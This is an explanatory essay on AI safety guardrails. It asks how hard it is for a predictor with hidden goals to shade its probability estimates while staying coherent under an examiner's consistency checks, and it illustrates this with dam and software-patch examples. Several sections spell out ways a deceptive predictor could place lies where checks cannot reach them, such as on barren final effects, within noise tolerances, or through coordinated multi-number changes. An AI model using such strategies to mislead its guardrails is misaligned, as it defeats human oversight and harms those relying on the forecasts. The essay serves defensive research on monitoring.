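# The cost to a goal-directed predictor of keeping false answers consistent

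## What is a lying predictor supposed to keep consistent?

A predictor is a system that takes a question and a context and returns a probability. Weather services run narrow predictors, but the kind discussed here would accept questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. For example, asked whether a company will have a serious outage by morning if it installs a software patch tonight, the predictor might return 5%.

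People and programs act on such numbers. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an AI agent proposes a consequential step, such as deploying a software patch, and the surrounding software first asks a predictor to estimate the likely benefits and harms. A predictor used this way is a guardrail. Suppose the guardrail blocks the patch if the estimated chance of harm is 5% and allows it if the estimate is 2%. A predictor that misstated its estimate by those three percentage points would in effect have decided whether the patch is deployed.

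A predictor shades an answer when it moves the answer away from its honest estimate, which is the probability it would give if it tried only to be accurate with the computation it has. An honest estimate can be badly wrong. For example, a predictor might return 2% because it has seen too little data, which is a mistake but not shading. A distorter is a predictor that shades some answers to bring about an outcome. It might return 2% when its own best calculation gives 5%, because 2% gets the patch installed.

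*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) defines a system as goal-directed if it favors one outcome over another when nothing else separates them. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favors winning over losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, but it would be if one class were given double weight. A goal is hidden if the designers never specified it and the system's answers don't disclose it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger of hidden goals to how models are currently trained. They learn to imitate text by people, who have goals, and developers then reward them for answers that evaluators like.

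Nobody can tell from a single probability whether a predictor has a goal, because a deliberately distorted 2% looks the same as a mistaken 2%. Bengio and colleagues describe a statistical signature of intention: a system reliably reaches an outcome that it would almost never reach without aiming for it. That signature takes time to appear, and some of the harm may have happened by then. A contradiction between two answers could show up much earlier.

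### Coherence, and why it is not truth

In a possible world, every statement is either true or false, and the laws of logic hold, so no world has both an outage of the payment system and no outage. Each world has a weight, and the weights sum to one. The probability of a statement is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. To find its probability given some context, we consider only the worlds where the context holds and calculate what share of their total weight belongs to worlds where the statement is true. A set of answers is coherent if a single assignment of weights could produce all of them.

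Here is a pair of answers that fails, both on the supposition that the patch goes in:

- A serious outage of some kind by morning: 2%.
- A serious outage of the payment system by morning: 3%.

Every serious outage of the payment system is also a serious outage, so no weighting can make the second answer larger than the first. A bettor who treats both numbers as fair prices will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, which probability theorists call a Dutch book. Suppose each ticket pays $100 if its event occurs, and the bets settle after the patch has gone in. The bettor buys the payment-system ticket for $3 and sells the any-outage ticket for $2, so he starts $1 down. If nothing fails, he loses that $1. If the payment system fails, he collects $100 and owes $100, so he still loses $1. If something else fails, he owes $100 and collects nothing, so he loses $101.

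If the answers are coherent, all the ticket prices come from a single probability distribution over possible worlds. Each ticket then costs exactly its average payout under that distribution, so any package of tickets breaks even on average and can't lose in every world.

The two outage questions have linked answers, meaning that logic or probability limits which values the answers can take together. An examiner is anyone who asks the predictor linked questions and looks for contradictions. The examiner can see that 2% and 3% are inconsistent without knowing anything about patches. Checking for contradictions is appealing because people will want to consult a powerful predictor mostly on matters where they can't check its answers directly.

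Pure coherence tests compare a predictor's answers only with one another, so a predictor with a complete and consistent false picture of the world passes all of them, however many questions the examiner asks. For example, a predictor might assign all its probability to one possible world, in which the patch is harmless and the Moon has a breathable atmosphere. Its answers would be absurd but consistent with one another.

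To do better, the examiner needs some facts to check answers against. A pinned fact is a question whose right answer the examiner already knows or can check, so the distorter must answer it truthfully. For example, the company's incident log might show how many earlier patches from the same supplier caused outages. The examiner would catch a distorter that contradicted the log, so the distorter has to accept the log and explain why tonight's patch is so much safer than the others. No amount of this questioning can rule out a false picture that agrees with itself and with every pinned fact, so the useful question is how much work it takes to maintain one.

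### The Scientist AI Predictor

The importance of that cost is clearest in the Scientist AI, a design proposed by Bengio and colleagues and a project of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. Its core is a predictor that is supposed to answer without regard to the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues define the ideal it should approximate as a Bayesian posterior. The calculation starts with prior weights over possible worlds and their causal laws, for instance weights that favor laws with short descriptions. Conditioning on a fixed body of data then raises the weight of whatever explains the data well. The honest answer to a question is the resulting probability. The ideal is automatically coherent because all these answers come from one distribution over worlds.

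The trained network only approximates the ideal, and Bengio and colleagues say that in practice it will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution. So even an honest predictor will sometimes contradict itself, and an examiner cannot conclude from a small contradiction that the predictor is lying.

Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. First, the data distinguish what someone claimed from what is true. Fornasiere and colleagues observe that if the internet filled up with declarations that the Earth is flat, a predictor trained on the relabeled data would learn more about the people making them without having to believe the claim. Second, training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, such as whether people like what follows. The predictor may still learn to forecast those consequences, including the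 effects of its own forecasts.

The Predictor is also stateless, meaning it keeps no memory from one question to the next, so its answer depends only on the question and context. A human liar remembers the story so far and extends it as new questions come. A stateless distorter has no record of what the examiner has already asked, so its lie has to be a fixed rule whose answer to each question fits its answers to all the others. Its story can't change between askings, because the same question in the same context always gets the same answer. Statelessness rules out only internal memory, though. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the surrounding software may add a history of earlier queries to the context, where a distorter could use it.

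As a guardrail, the Predictor estimates the probability of a harm H twice, once on the supposition that the system releases an answer and once on the supposition that it withholds it. The rule works with log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The system withholds the answer if

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α,

with α a threshold that the designers choose. For an agent's proposed action, the comparison would be with a cautious default. Put the patch through this rule with α = 1, and say the risk of an outage without the patch is 1%. An honest 5% raises the log-odds by 1.65, and the guardrail blocks the patch. A shaded 2% raises them by only 0.70, and the patch goes in.

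The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues concerns harms that need either very large errors or many errors that work together, rather than one such lie. In their example, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot might require its guardrail to wrongly approve 100 turns of conversation with each user, for a total of 10,000 false judgments of safety. Each judgment must be consistent with the others and with whatever cover story explains them. They conclude in the abstract that the constraints that secure accuracy also "make coordinated deception costly".

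Much of the argument depends on that sentence, and the cost it refers to is in training. Bengio and colleagues do not work out how much computation or storage a coherent deception would take. The case is still theoretical, and they specify the relabeling of data only as a list of requirements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions. That case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

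### Two ways to lie and three ways to pay

Suppose an honest predictor and a distorter have the same data and the same computing budget. The distorter shades one answer far enough to change a decision, and an examiner then asks linked questions, some of them about pinned facts. How much more computation than the honest predictor must the distorter use to keep the examiner from finding a contradiction? If it can't use more, will it contradict itself, or can it stay consistent by altering only a handful of answers? The honest predictor has to be the baseline because working out what a large body of evidence implies is hard even for an honest system.

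A distorter has two basic strategies. It can adopt a false world model, a complete probability distribution different from the honest one, and derive all its answers from that. Or it can apply a local patch, changing one answer or a few and leaving all the others at the honest estimate. (The word is unlucky in an example about software; the "local patch" is to the answers.) The outage questions show the difference:

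| If the company installs the software | Honest estimate | Local patch | False world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any serious outage | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Serious outage of the payment system | 3% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Serious outage, payment system unaffected | 2% | 2% | 0.8% |
| No serious outage | 95% | 95% | 98% |

The local patch changes one number, which makes its answers inconsistent. Its first and last rows should add up to 100% but add up to 97%, and it gives the payment system a higher probability of failing than the probability that anything fails at all. The false world model multiplies the probability of every outage by 0.4 and moves the remainder to the worlds without an outage. Its answers to these four questions are consistent. But the examiner can also ask about the supplier's record, the test results, the engineers' confidence and the price of insurance against downtime, and the false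 model needs a consistent answer to each.

Mixtures are possible, and Bengio and colleagues seem to describe one in a worry they leave unresolved about their own design. They concede that a goal-directed process inside the network might produce generally coherent explanations while steering only the answers that matter for safety. They reply that the process would have to either reveal itself in the explanations or sustain a coherent pattern of deviations, and that sustaining such a pattern would take substantial resources.

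A distorter can need extra computation when it answers. It may have to calculate the honest estimate as well as the false one, to get the pinned facts right and to know how far to distort the rest. This roughly doubles the work if the false model is as easy to calculate with as the honest one, and could increase it much more if the false model is harder to use.

The distorter must also store information in its weights, the numbers a network learns in training, to determine which answers to distort and by how much. This information might take up very little space if a single rule generated all the distortions, but ten thousand unrelated exceptions would take up a lot.

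The last difficulty for a lying predictor arises in training. In the Scientist AI design, the loss, which is the score that training is meant to reduce, reaches zero only if every answer equals the ideal posterior, so distorting an answer raises it. Bengio and colleagues also require training to give real weight to the questions about harm that the guardrail relies on, which are the ones a lying predictor would have the most reason to distort. They also argue that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, because predictors with the necessary coordination are rare.

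A predictor can lower one of these costs by raising another, so a low figure for one of them proves little. Amortized inference, for example, means training a network to give in one pass the answer that a long calculation would have produced. The Scientist AI depends on it because it can't calculate the posterior exactly. If training had already built the false world into a distorter's weights, the distorter might likewise answer as fast as an honest predictor, and an examiner who timed its replies would not detect the distortion.

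## Which other answers must move when one answer is shaded?

How far a lie has to spread depends on how the events it concerns cause one another. A dam with three uncertain events is enough to show this. Its gate may be faulty tonight (F), a fault tends to set off an alarm (S), and a fault may also let the reservoir overflow (O). The predictor's honest estimates are:

- The gate is faulty: 30%.
- The alarm sounds: 80% if the gate is faulty, 10% if it works.
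- The reservoir overflows: 50% if the gate is faulty, 2% if it works.

We also assume that the alarm and the overflow are related only through the gate, so someone who already knows the state of the gate learns nothing more about the overflow by hearing the alarm. In other words, S and O are conditionally independent given F.

Every other answer follows from these numbers. An overflow can happen with a faulty gate or a working one, and so can an alarm, so we add up the two cases:

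P(O) = 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.164

P(S) = 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.31

P(O and S) = 0.30 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.121

P(O given S) = P(O and S) / P(S) = 0.392

Suppose the dam's operators will evacuate a downstream campsite if the chance of an overflow is above 5%, and a distorter's goal is to keep the campsite open. The distorter has to report P(O) = 0.05.

If the distorter changes only its answer for an overflow to 5%, it still gives 12.1% for an overflow together with an alarm. Those answers are incoherent, because an overflow can't be less likely than an overflow with an alarm. To stay coherent, the distorter can find a false premise that would give 5%.

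The distorter could bring P(O) to 0.05 by lying about the state of the gate. If P(F) is f, then P(O) = 0.5f + 0.02(1 − f), which equals 0.05 when f = 0.0625. In this gate lie, the distorter claims that the gate is almost certainly fine but is honest about what a fault would do. The distorter could instead lie about how often a fault causes an overflow. If P(F) stays at 0.30 and P(O given F) is q, then P(O) = 0.30q + 0.014, which equals 0.05 when q = 0.12. In this overflow lie, the distorter admits that the gate may well be faulty but claims that faulty gates seldom cause overflows.

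| Question | Honest estimate | Local patch | Gate lie | Overflow lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty gate | 30% | 30% | 6.25% | 30% |
| Alarm | 31% | 31% | 14.4% | 31% |
| Overflow | 16.4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Overflow and alarm | 12.1% | 12.1% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Overflow, if the alarm sounds | 39.2% | 39.2% | 18.7% | 9.7% |
| Overflow, if the gate is faulty | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| Faulty gate, if the alarm sounds | 77.4% | 77.4% | 34.8% | 77.4% |
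| Faulty gate, if the reservoir overflows | 91.5% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 72.0% |

Both lies are coherent, but the gate lie lowers the predicted chance of an alarm by more than half, and an examiner may well know how often alarms sound. Suppose the operators run 200 dams in the same condition, and the alarm sounded at 62 of them on a comparable night. At the distorter's rate of 14.4%, the examiner would expect about 29 alarms, and chance would usually keep the count within ten of that, so the examiner can reject that rate. The overflow lie predicts 62 alarms, the same number as the honest estimate.

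### How much room the examiner leaves

A local patch can sometimes survive, because linked answers often limit one another without determining one another. For any two events A and B,

max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The local patch violated the upper limit. The lower limit holds because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 100% must overlap by at least the excess. If the examiner asks about nothing else, any value between the limits is coherent.

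Suppose the examiner has asked only about the overflow (16.4%) and the alarm (31%). A distorter could then put the chance of both together anywhere from 0 to 16.4%, so it could report 0 instead of 12.1% without changing either of the other answers.

Our distorter needs to shade P(O) itself, which is harder. If the answers for the alarm (31%) and for both together (12.1%) stay fixed, P(O) can be anything from 12.1% to 81.1%. The distorter can therefore raise P(O) far above the honest 16.4% but can lower it only to 12.1%, so it cannot answer 5%. If it must also give the chance of an overflow without an alarm, and that answer stays at the honest 4.3%, then P(O) must be 12.1% + 4.3% = 16.4%.

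In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built an automated examiner from ten rules of this kind and tested it on language models that forecast events. Some of the rules limit an answer to a range, while others are equations that determine it exactly. One of the equations requires P(O) to equal P(O given F) × P(F) + P(O given not F) × P(not F). An examiner with honest answers to the questions on the right-hand side can calculate P(O) without asking for it.

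In practice, though, an examiner has to tolerate some noise, which gives a distorter back some room to shade its answers. Paleka and colleagues score a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They fail a pair of answers only if it scores at least about 0.01, the score for giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. If the distorter reports 5% for an overflow and leaves "no overflow" at the honest 83.6%, the pair scores 0.037 and fails. But the pair would pass if it reported 9.8% for an overflow, which would be low enough to avoid an evacuation if the operators' threshold were 10% rather than 5%.

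### Where a lie stops spreading

A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects, plus a table for each event that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The dam's network has one arrow from the gate to the alarm and one from the gate to the overflow. Multiplying the matching entries from each table gives the probability of each possible world, so a distorter that changes a table and recalculates every answer from the tables stays coherent. The gate lie changes the gate's table, and the overflow lie changes one number in the overflow's table.

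The arrows also show which answers can stay unchanged. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) gives a procedure for finding the tables a question might depend on without looking at the numbers. It sends an imaginary ball through the network from the event in question. Events that the question takes as given either block the ball or bounce it back, depending on the direction it comes from. If the procedure doesn't pick out a table, changing that table can't change the answer.

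To answer whether the alarm will sound, the procedure selects the tables for the alarm and the gate, so the lie about the gate changes the answer and the lie about overflow can't. If the question supposes that the gate is faulty, only the alarm's table matters. The answer then stays at 80% under both lies, because the alarm is conditionally independent of the rest of the dam once the gate's state is given.

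So an event with no effects of its own is a convenient place for a lie. *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) calls an event barren if a question neither asks nor supposes anything about the event or any of its effects, and explains that deleting barren events from the network doesn't change the answer. The overflow is barren for every question that doesn't mention it, so a lie in its table can't affect the answers to those questions.

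The overflow lie changes almost as many answers as the gate lie. There are 27 questions that ask whether one of the three events happens while treating each of the other two as true, false or unknown. The gate lie changes the answers to 15 of them, and the overflow lie changes 14. The two lies differ much more on the six questions that don't mention an overflow, where the gate lie changes four answers and the overflow lie changes none. An examiner is more likely to have the facts for those six, since alarms and gate inspections are common and overflows are rare.

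The gap widens if the cause has more effects. Suppose a faulty gate has ten symptoms, such as seepage, vibration and a strained motor, instead of one. The network then has twelve events, and the examiner can ask how likely each of the 66 pairs of events is to occur together. The gate lie changes all 66 answers, whereas the overflow lie changes only the 11 that involve an overflow.

The number of answers a lie changes doesn't determine how far it changes them. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, Chan and Darwiche (2012) compare two distributions by the largest and smallest ratios between the probabilities they give to the same world. From these ratios they derive a limit on how far any answer can differ. By this measure the gate lie is slightly milder, because it can change the odds of anything by a factor of at most 6.4, compared with 7.3 for the overflow lie. An examiner who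 can detect only large errors might therefore be more likely to catch the overflow lie, at least if some of the pinned facts concern overflows.

A distorter may also have a choice of which numbers to falsify. In an example from Chan and Darwiche, there is smoke in a building and people are leaving, and the network gives a 2.87% chance that someone has tampered with the fire alarm. They ask which changes to the network's numbers would bring this below 1%. If only one number may change, it has to be the general rate of tampering, which must fall from 2% to 0.7%. But changing several numbers in the alarm's table at once also works, so a distorter could leave the tampering rate alone if the examiner knew it. Chan and Darwiche developed the method for debugging networks, and their software finds such changes automatically.

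The altered number doesn't have to look suspicious, either. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2014) describes a network in which an infinitesimal change to one table entry moves an answer by 0.5. This can happen only with entries very close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change in probability can change the odds enormously.

### Repairing the side effects

The distorter could keep its lie about the gates and tell a second lie about how often the alarm goes off at working gates. If it said that only 6.25% of gates are faulty and that the alarm goes off at 27.7% of working gates instead of 10%, its answers would still imply that the alarm sounds 31% of the time. The examiner could then test the alarm at a working gate.

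Questions that run backwards, from effects to causes, make repairs harder. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) considers a single cause with a single effect. Changing either the probability of the cause or the mechanism changes both the probability of the effect and the probabilities of the cause given the effect. In the dam example, if the reservoir overflows, the honest predictor is 91.5% sure that a fault is to blame. The gate lie lowers this to 62.5%, and the overflow lie lowers it to 72%. An examiner with good records of what caused past overflows could object to either.

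To keep these backward answers accurate, both for nights with an overflow and for nights without one, the distorter has to change three numbers in two tables. P(F) falls to 21.6%, P(O given F) to 21.2%, and P(O given not F) to 0.5%. Even then, the chance of an alarm drops from 31% to 25.1%, so the distorter needs another false answer if the examiner has the alarm records.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) finds the same asymmetry in physical changes, using the example of a child starting a ball on a track. An older child will tend to start the ball higher up, which changes the cause but not the mechanism. Changing the distribution of the effect without changing what the effect indicates about the cause takes contrived adjustments to more than one thing.

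The overflow lie needs no such contrivance, which makes it hard to recognize as a lie. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) hypothesizes that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes to only a few causal mechanisms. A real improvement to the dam, such as a higher wall, might lower P(O given F) from 50% to 12% without affecting the gate or the alarm. An honest predictor would then give exactly the answers in the last column of the table. The examiner therefore can't tell the lie from the improvement without some knowledge of this dam or others like it.

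### A mechanism has a history

The overflow lie is a claim about how faulty gates behave, and there have been faulty gates before. Bengio and colleagues require every future event in their design to share its causal mechanism with some past event, just as the same laws of physics apply today and tomorrow. A predictor that meets this requirement can't hold that faulty gates led to overflows half the time in the past but that a faulty gate has only a 12% chance of leading to one tonight, all else equal.

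Suppose the records include 20 nights with a faulty gate, and the reservoir overflowed on ten of them. If the true overflow rate on such nights were 12%, the chance of seeing ten or more overflows would be about 1 in 28,000. So the examiner can refute the overflow lie with a fairly short record, as long as it shows how often the reservoir overflowed when the gate was faulty.

The distorter could reply that tonight is different because, for example, this dam has a backup spillway that the others lacked, and a working spillway cuts the risk to 2% even if the gate is faulty. To get from 50% down to 12%, it would have to give a 79% chance that the spillway exists and works. It would then face questions about who built the spillway, when someone last inspected it and why it isn't on the plans.

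For a single lie, Bengio and colleagues seem to overstate the effect when they write that fixing one fact "propagates consistency pressure across the entire dataset". The overflow lie puts no pressure on the alarm records, however many there are. It does put pressure on the records of other dams, through the shared mechanism, and would also affect the forecasts for every other faulty gate. The pressure against the lie depends on how many of those cases are in the data.

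This is a weakness when a guardrail has to judge a kind of accident that has never happened. There may be no record of the last step, which is the one a distorter would choose to falsify. The examiner's best hope is that the new accident breaks down into familiar steps. For instance, engineers may never have seen a particular dam fail, but they know a good deal about how fast water rises behind a closed gate.

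### The same event in other words

So far each event has corresponded to one question, but people can ask about an overflow in any number of ways. If the distorter says 5%, it must also say:

- 95% that the reservoir will not overflow (negation).
- 5% that water will come over the top of the dam (paraphrase).
- At most 5% that the reservoir will overflow before dawn (entailment, since this implies an overflow).
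- At most 5% that the reservoir will overflow and the road will flood (conjunction).

Entailment constrains the distorter in only one direction. Any statement that implies an overflow must get an estimate of 5% or less, even if its honest estimate was higher. A statement that an overflow implies, such as "the reservoir will fill up tonight", only has to be at least as likely as the overflow, so an honest estimate of 40% can stay unchanged. A distorter that exaggerated the danger might instead have to raise its estimate for a full reservoir, but could leave its estimate for an overflow before dawn unchanged.

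Such questions are easy to produce in bulk. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write the negations, paraphrases and combinations, and used another model call to check that each set had the intended logical relation. They then asked the forecaster each question separately. They tested most of their forecasters on 5,000 sets of questions.

A distorter might be able to change every wording of a fact at once. Bengio and colleagues expect their predictor to learn one shared representation of a fact, because that is the most compact way to account for all the paraphrases, translations and contradictions in its data. They see this as an obstacle to hidden meanings, since a divergent reading of a statement would take longer to describe and would fit the related evidence badly. But a shared representation would also help a distorter that had changed the fact itself, because the false probability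 would carry over to every paraphrase. Experiments are needed to find out whether false facts spread this way in existing language models.

Asking the same questions in new wordings multiplies the number of answers a lie affects. Suppose the examiner has ten ways of asking about each of the twelve events in the larger network, with nothing else supposed. The gate lie then requires changing 120 answers and the overflow lie requires changing ten, although each began as a single false number. The number of answers that must move therefore depends heavily on where the distorter places the lie. A lie is easiest to keep consistent when it is about a final effect whose mechanism the examiner has no records to check.

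## How much computation does coherence cost an honest predictor?

A distorter that changes one number in the dam's tables and recalculates every answer does the same arithmetic as an honest predictor, so we need to know how much computation honest answers take. No general predictor with limited time can be fully coherent, and researchers have measured how far today's language models fall short.

### A few worlds are enough

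Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a list of statements, each with a stated probability, is coherent. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) traces it to George Boole in 1854 and credits Nilsson with bringing it to computer scientists in 1986. If the statements concern 20 events that may or may not happen, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible worlds. The list is coherent if a single weighting of these worlds produces every stated probability.

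If n answers are coherent, some weighting that gives nonzero weight to at most n + 1 of those worlds produces them all. Such a weighting is called a witness. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) credits this result to Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) and derives it from a theorem in geometry by Carathéodory.

The dam example shows why this holds. Its three events make eight worlds, and the honest estimates give some weight to each. Suppose the examiner asks only how likely a faulty gate (30%), an alarm (31%) and an overflow (16.4%) are. We can take 1.26 percentage points from the world where the reservoir overflows with a working gate and a silent alarm, and another 1.26 from the world with a faulty gate and an alarm but no overflow. We then add 1.26 points to the world where all three events happen and 1.26 to the world where none does. Each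 event loses 1.26 points in one world and gains them in another, so the three answers stay the same, but the first world now has no weight. Only the three answers and the total weight have to stay fixed, which makes four quantities. As long as more than four worlds have weight, a similar shift can remove all the weight from at least one of them, and we can repeat this until at most four are left.

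| World | Honest answers | Overflow shaded to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty gate, alarm, overflow | 16.4% | 5% |
| Faulty gate, alarm, no overflow | 13.6% | 25% |
| Working gate, alarm, no overflow | 1% | 1% |
| Working gate, no alarm, no overflow | 69% | 69% |

The last column shows a coherent lie that keeps the honest estimates for the gate and the alarm. Coherence over n questions therefore never requires a complete alternative world. For 50 questions about 20 events, 51 worlds are enough, with a total of 1,020 true-or-false entries and 51 weights.

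However, a witness fits only the questions it was made for. The four honest worlds give a 52.9% chance of an overflow if the alarm sounds, whereas the honest estimate is 39.2%. They give no answer to a question that supposes a silent alarm at a faulty gate, because none of them includes that case. A stateless distorter must choose its worlds before it knows what the examiner will ask, and each additional pinned fact may require another world.

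### Finding a contradiction can be hard

NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Probabilistic satisfiability is in NP because the n + 1 worlds are such a proof, though finding them can take extremely long. If every probability on the list is 100%, the problem is to decide whether any world makes all the statements true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is as hard as anything in NP and has no known fast solution. Because probabilistic satisfiability includes this problem as a special case, it too is as hard as anything in NP. Problems in NP that are this hard are called NP-complete.

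Probabilities can make a problem hard even when the statements are simple. Suppose five pumps sit in a ring around a tank, and the control system never lets two neighbors run together. A predictor gives each pump a 45% chance of running at noon. Any four of these answers are coherent, so an examiner who compared four at a time would find nothing wrong. But all five together are incoherent, because at most two pumps can run at once. The average number running therefore can't be more than 2, and the five probabilities add up to 2.25.

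Each rule about the pumps mentions only two of them. Checking whether any world satisfies a list of such rules is easy, but *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* notes that the problem becomes NP-hard once the statements have probabilities. With hundreds of pumps in an irregular layout, even finding the largest number that can run together is NP-hard.

The examiner can't avoid this difficulty by using a checklist. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) addresses whether a manageable list of linear rules, such as the Fréchet bounds, could guarantee that answers about events and their combinations are coherent. Once the answers cover combinations of two or more events, no such list exists unless P = NP. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has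 a fast solution.

A predictor with coherent answers could prove they are coherent by listing n + 1 worlds. An examiner who suspects a contradiction can propose a Dutch book, but must then confirm that it loses money in every world, and there may be a million of them. These results concern the worst case. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* explains that in practice most solvers use linear programming and add worlds only as they need them. The examiner also doesn't have to find every contradiction, only one large enough to be suspicious.

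### Calculating the honest answers

An honest predictor avoids this problem if it calculates every answer from the same Bayesian network. But that calculation is NP-hard, as Cooper (1990) showed in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*.

Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that a network can encode a satisfiability problem. For example, 30 fair coins can stand for the unknowns in a puzzle. Each condition of the puzzle becomes an event that the coins determine, so its table contains only 0% and 100%, and a final event happens only if all the conditions hold. (Combining the conditions two at a time keeps the tables small.) If seven of the 2^30 possible coin outcomes solve the puzzle, the final event has a probability of exactly 7/2^30, so a predictor that could calculate this probability would have counted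 the solutions. Problems at least as hard as counting solutions are #P-hard, and complexity theorists believe they are much harder than finding a single solution.

An approximate answer is sometimes easy to get. A predictor could simulate 10,000 nights at the dam and count the overflows, and its estimate would typically be within about 0.4 percentage points of the right answer. If it used the same 10,000 nights for every question, its answers would also be coherent, because they would all come from one weighting of worlds. Coherence alone therefore takes little computation, but it takes a lot when the answers must also be accurate about rare situations. Suppose the predictor is asked how likely it is that the first coin came up heads, given that the coins solved the puzzle. Only one simulation in 153 million would solve it, and the predictor would have to discard the rest.

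Dagum and Luby proved in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993) that approximating the answer does not avoid this difficulty in general. Huggins distinguishes absolute approximations, which are within a fixed distance of the right answer, such as three percentage points, from relative approximations, which are within a fixed factor of it. Dagum and Luby showed that both are NP-hard, and Roth showed in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that relative approximation is as hard as counting solutions. A guardrail for rare harms needs a relative approximation, because an answer that may be off by three points can't distinguish a 5% risk from a 2% risk.

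The hard cases rely on tables with probabilities at or near 0% and 100%. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives a fast randomized method for networks without such tables. The method's condition compares the highest and lowest probabilities that an outcome can have as its causes vary. For an overflow at the dam these are 50% and 2%, a ratio of 25, the largest in that network. As long as the largest ratio doesn't grow too fast with the size of the network, the method finds a relative approximation in a reasonable time. Huggins concludes that determinism is what makes inference hard. This is a problem for a predictor that answers in ordinary language, because negation, paraphrase and entailment are all deterministic links.

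Inference is also easy if the network has a simple enough shape. Suppose a river has 100 dams, and the chance that each one overflows depends only on whether the dam above it overflowed. There are about 10^30 possible worlds, but the predictor can start at the top and work downstream with two multiplications per dam. In general, an exact method can remove events from the calculation one at a time. Each removal leaves a table that covers all the events still tied to the one removed, and the table doubles in size with every additional event. The treewidth of a network is the number of events in the largest of these tables, when events are removed in the order that keeps that table smallest. The river has a treewidth of 1. A square grid of 400 sites that affect their neighbors has a treewidth of about 20, so its largest table has about a million entries. For a given treewidth, the work grows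 only in proportion to the number of events.

Nobody knows the treewidth of everything a general predictor would have to reason about, but it is probably far too high for exact calculation. The predictor in the Scientist AI design can therefore answer in two ways. It can answer in a single pass through the network, though Bengio and colleagues call such answers "potentially incoherent". Alternatively, a second model, the Explainer, can propose statements that might bear on the question, and the predictor averages over whether they are true. This averaging is meant to improve coherence but takes more computation.

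### Estimates made in limited time

Some questions can be answered by logic alone, but only after a long calculation. Suppose engineers ask whether a program that simulates the dam will print "overflow" for tonight's readings. The program's output follows from arithmetic, so a coherent predictor has to answer 0% or 100%. A predictor without the time to run the program might sensibly say 16%. The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities that can change through thinking alone, without new evidence, dynamic probabilities. They can't fully obey the probability axioms, because the axioms require certainty about everything that logic can prove or disprove.

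More time doesn't entirely solve the problem. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) note that a coherent predictor would have to assign 100% probability to every theorem of arithmetic, which no algorithm can do. They propose a weaker standard for algorithms that keep improving their estimates. Suppose a fast procedure produces an endless series of triples of statements, each with exactly one provably true statement. The sum of the algorithm's three probabilities must then approach 100%, even if the proofs are far too long for it to find.

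The predictor that can't run the program can still check that its probabilities for "it will print overflow" and "it will not print overflow" add up to 100%. An examiner might reasonably treat a mismatch there as more suspicious than one that takes a long proof to expose, although ordinary language models get even negation wrong.

### How far do language models miss?

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency checks in 2023 to evaluate models on questions without known answers, and Paleka and colleagues developed them into betting scores for forecasters. Researchers have since tested newer models on subjects like stock returns and fictional factories. The models have no obvious reason to lie about these subjects, so their contradictions give an idea of how incoherent an honest predictor would be.

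Models have mixed results on the simplest rules of probability. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether five models ever gave a combination of events a higher probability than one of its parts. In English, three of them never did, and the worst did so in 10% of cases. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested negation with 160 items that each had exactly one of three possible labels, asking separately whether a label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the total was off by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Variation between repeats of the same question would account for only 1.3 points.

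Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, and found that its coherence depended on how they obtained its probabilities. When the model wrote a number, its probabilities for a statement and its negation missed a sum of 100% by 12.2 points. When the researchers calculated the probabilities from the model's first output token, the sums missed by 29.3 points, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. On average, the written probabilities summed to more than 100% and the token probabilities to less. An examiner therefore needs a baseline for the way a predictor reports its answers.

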